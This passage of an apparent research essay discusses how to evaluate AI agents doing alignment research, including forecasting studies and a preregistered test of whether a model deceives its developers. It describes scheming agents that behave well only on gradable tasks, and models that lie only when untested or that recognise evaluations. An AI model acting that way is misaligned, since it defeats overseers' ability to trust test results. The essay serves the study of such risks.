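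Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their tests are only proxies for behaviour in deployment. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. They also note that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or rare, and that others may appear only when an agent works for days. Restricting agents to measurable problems makes the agents' results more trustworthy, but leaves people to do the rest of the research at human speed.

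### Evaluating the work and the worker

Carlsmith hopes to extend automation further by evaluating both the research and the process that produced it. A preregistered plan is mainly evidence about the process. Detectives also consider both the story and how it was produced when they judge an alibi. A detailed, consistent story is good evidence partly because most people would struggle to invent one, so it is weak evidence from someone who could do so easily.

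He suggests several experiments on whether people can supervise work they do not fully understand. Researchers could withhold recent results in string theory from a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reach the same results. They could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether AI help lets people find them. They could also build a simulated society, ask agents to predict its future, and then run the simulation to check the predictions.

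Another proposal uses problems of increasing difficulty. If people can grade levels 1 and 2 but not level 3, they can train an agent on level 1 and test it on level 2. Success would be some evidence that the agent can also manage level 3. But the step from 2 to 3 may differ from the step before it, especially if level 3 is the first level at which nobody can catch a false answer. The method also fails if the agent is scheming, because it could behave well only on the levels people can grade.

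Carlsmith thinks agents could do much of this empirical work and so make conceptual research easier to automate. The main question dividing him from Bowkis and colleagues is whether success on questions with known answers predicts success on questions without them. Bowkis and colleagues accept that it might, but point out that nobody can measure this directly.

### Questions with withheld answers

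Researchers can at least test agents' judgement on questions that someone else can answer. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had language models propose 288 changes to programs for eight machine-learning competitions and ran each changed program. They then gave five models the task, the original code and score, and the proposed change, and asked them to predict the new score.

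The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, correctly predicted the direction of the change for 82% of the ideas. Its predictions explained about half of the variation in the results (R² = 0.49), compared with 13% for the weakest model, Kimi K3. Opus 5.5's R² ranged from 0.94 on classifying toxic comments to 0.39 on identifying dog breeds, so an agent that predicts well in one area may predict poorly in another. The models were no more optimistic about their own ideas than about other models' ideas.

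Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. When a score changed by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted about 1.2. But a good forecaster with incomplete information should make predictions that are less extreme than the results. The published figures imply that when Opus 5.5 predicts a change of one standard deviation, the actual change averages about 0.8 (0.49 / 0.61, where 0.61 is the slope of its predictions against the results). An agent that writes a predicted improvement into its plan should therefore expect a somewhat smaller one.

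An answer is withheld only if the agent cannot look it up. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) separates questions by whether the answer appeared before or after each model's training data ended. On yes-or-no questions from the later group, a Claude Sonnet model was right 57% of the time without web search, 67% with it, and 58% when the search had a date cutoff. Most of the gain from search had probably come from finding the published answer.

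These tests all have a clear score, so they are easier to grade than the judgements that worry Bowkis and colleagues. A test closer to those judgements would be to ask an agent what a result implies about a new setting. For example, Chen and colleagues' agents optimised a method against a single prompt-injection benchmark, and it failed on two others. Researchers could show an agent this method and ask how it would do on the other two. If the agent confidently predicted success on both, researchers shouldn't trust its views on generalisation, at least for this kind of problem. With a few hundred such questions, researchers could measure how often the agent is right when it says it is 90% sure.

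### One claim about deception

An agent can preregister a test of part of the claim "This model will not deceive its developers after deployment." The agent could ask the model factual questions neutrally, then pressure it to give false answers in 3,000 new conversations, and withdraw the claim if the model knowingly gives even one false answer.

Suppose the model tells no lies in the test. Its true rate of lying could still be as high as 0.1%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval, which would mean up to 1,000 lies in a million similar conversations a day. Testing more conversations without finding a lie would lower that limit, but only for conversations like those in the test. If the model lies only when it has access to its own training code, and no test includes that access, it will pass every test, so the result is not evidence that it is honest in that situation.

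The agent should therefore divide the claim before it runs anything. For ten studies of this model, the locked plan could include the following list:

| Assumption | Studies that depend on it | What would count against it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge recognises false answers | Seven that use the same judge | It misses more than 2 of 20 planted lies | Testable now |
| Honesty survives further training | All ten | The model lies more after training on other tasks | Testable now, at some cost |
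| The model does not behave better because it recognises a test | All ten | It lies more in realistic copies of office work than in obvious tests | Partly testable |
| Deployment will bring no new kind of reason or opportunity to deceive | All ten | Events after deployment | Not testable beforehand |
| Deception means stating something the model knows to be false | All ten | A strong argument that harmful omissions should count too | A matter for argument |

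A preregistered check can settle the first two rows reasonably well. A pass on the third is weaker evidence, because the model might recognise the realistic copies as well. Chen and colleagues took a useful precaution in their trial on Claude Opus 4.8 by rejecting any training method that made the model more aware of being evaluated. No experiment before deployment can settle the fourth row. For the fifth, reviewers could rate the arguments as Cooper and colleagues' experts did, but they would still have to decide.

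The plan should also specify how the agent will combine the ten results. The agent could report the chance of deception for several values of q, the probability that a deceptive model can recognise the tests, instead of multiplying the results together. If the chance of deception starts at 50%, ten passes reduce it to 5% when q is 5%, 17% when q is 20%, and 29% when q is 40%. Nobody knows the right value of q, and choosing one is itself a hard-to-supervise task. But readers can see that the chance of deception depends far more on q than on the number of studies, and they can substitute their own value.

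An agent might list five harmless assumptions and leave out the one that matters, so someone who did not design the studies should add to the list before the plan is final. The harness can then limit the wording of the claim. If the first two rows pass and the rest stay open, the agent may report that the model gave no knowingly false answers in 3,000 conversations of the listed kinds, but not that the model will be honest after deployment. It must print the open assumptions beside the claim.
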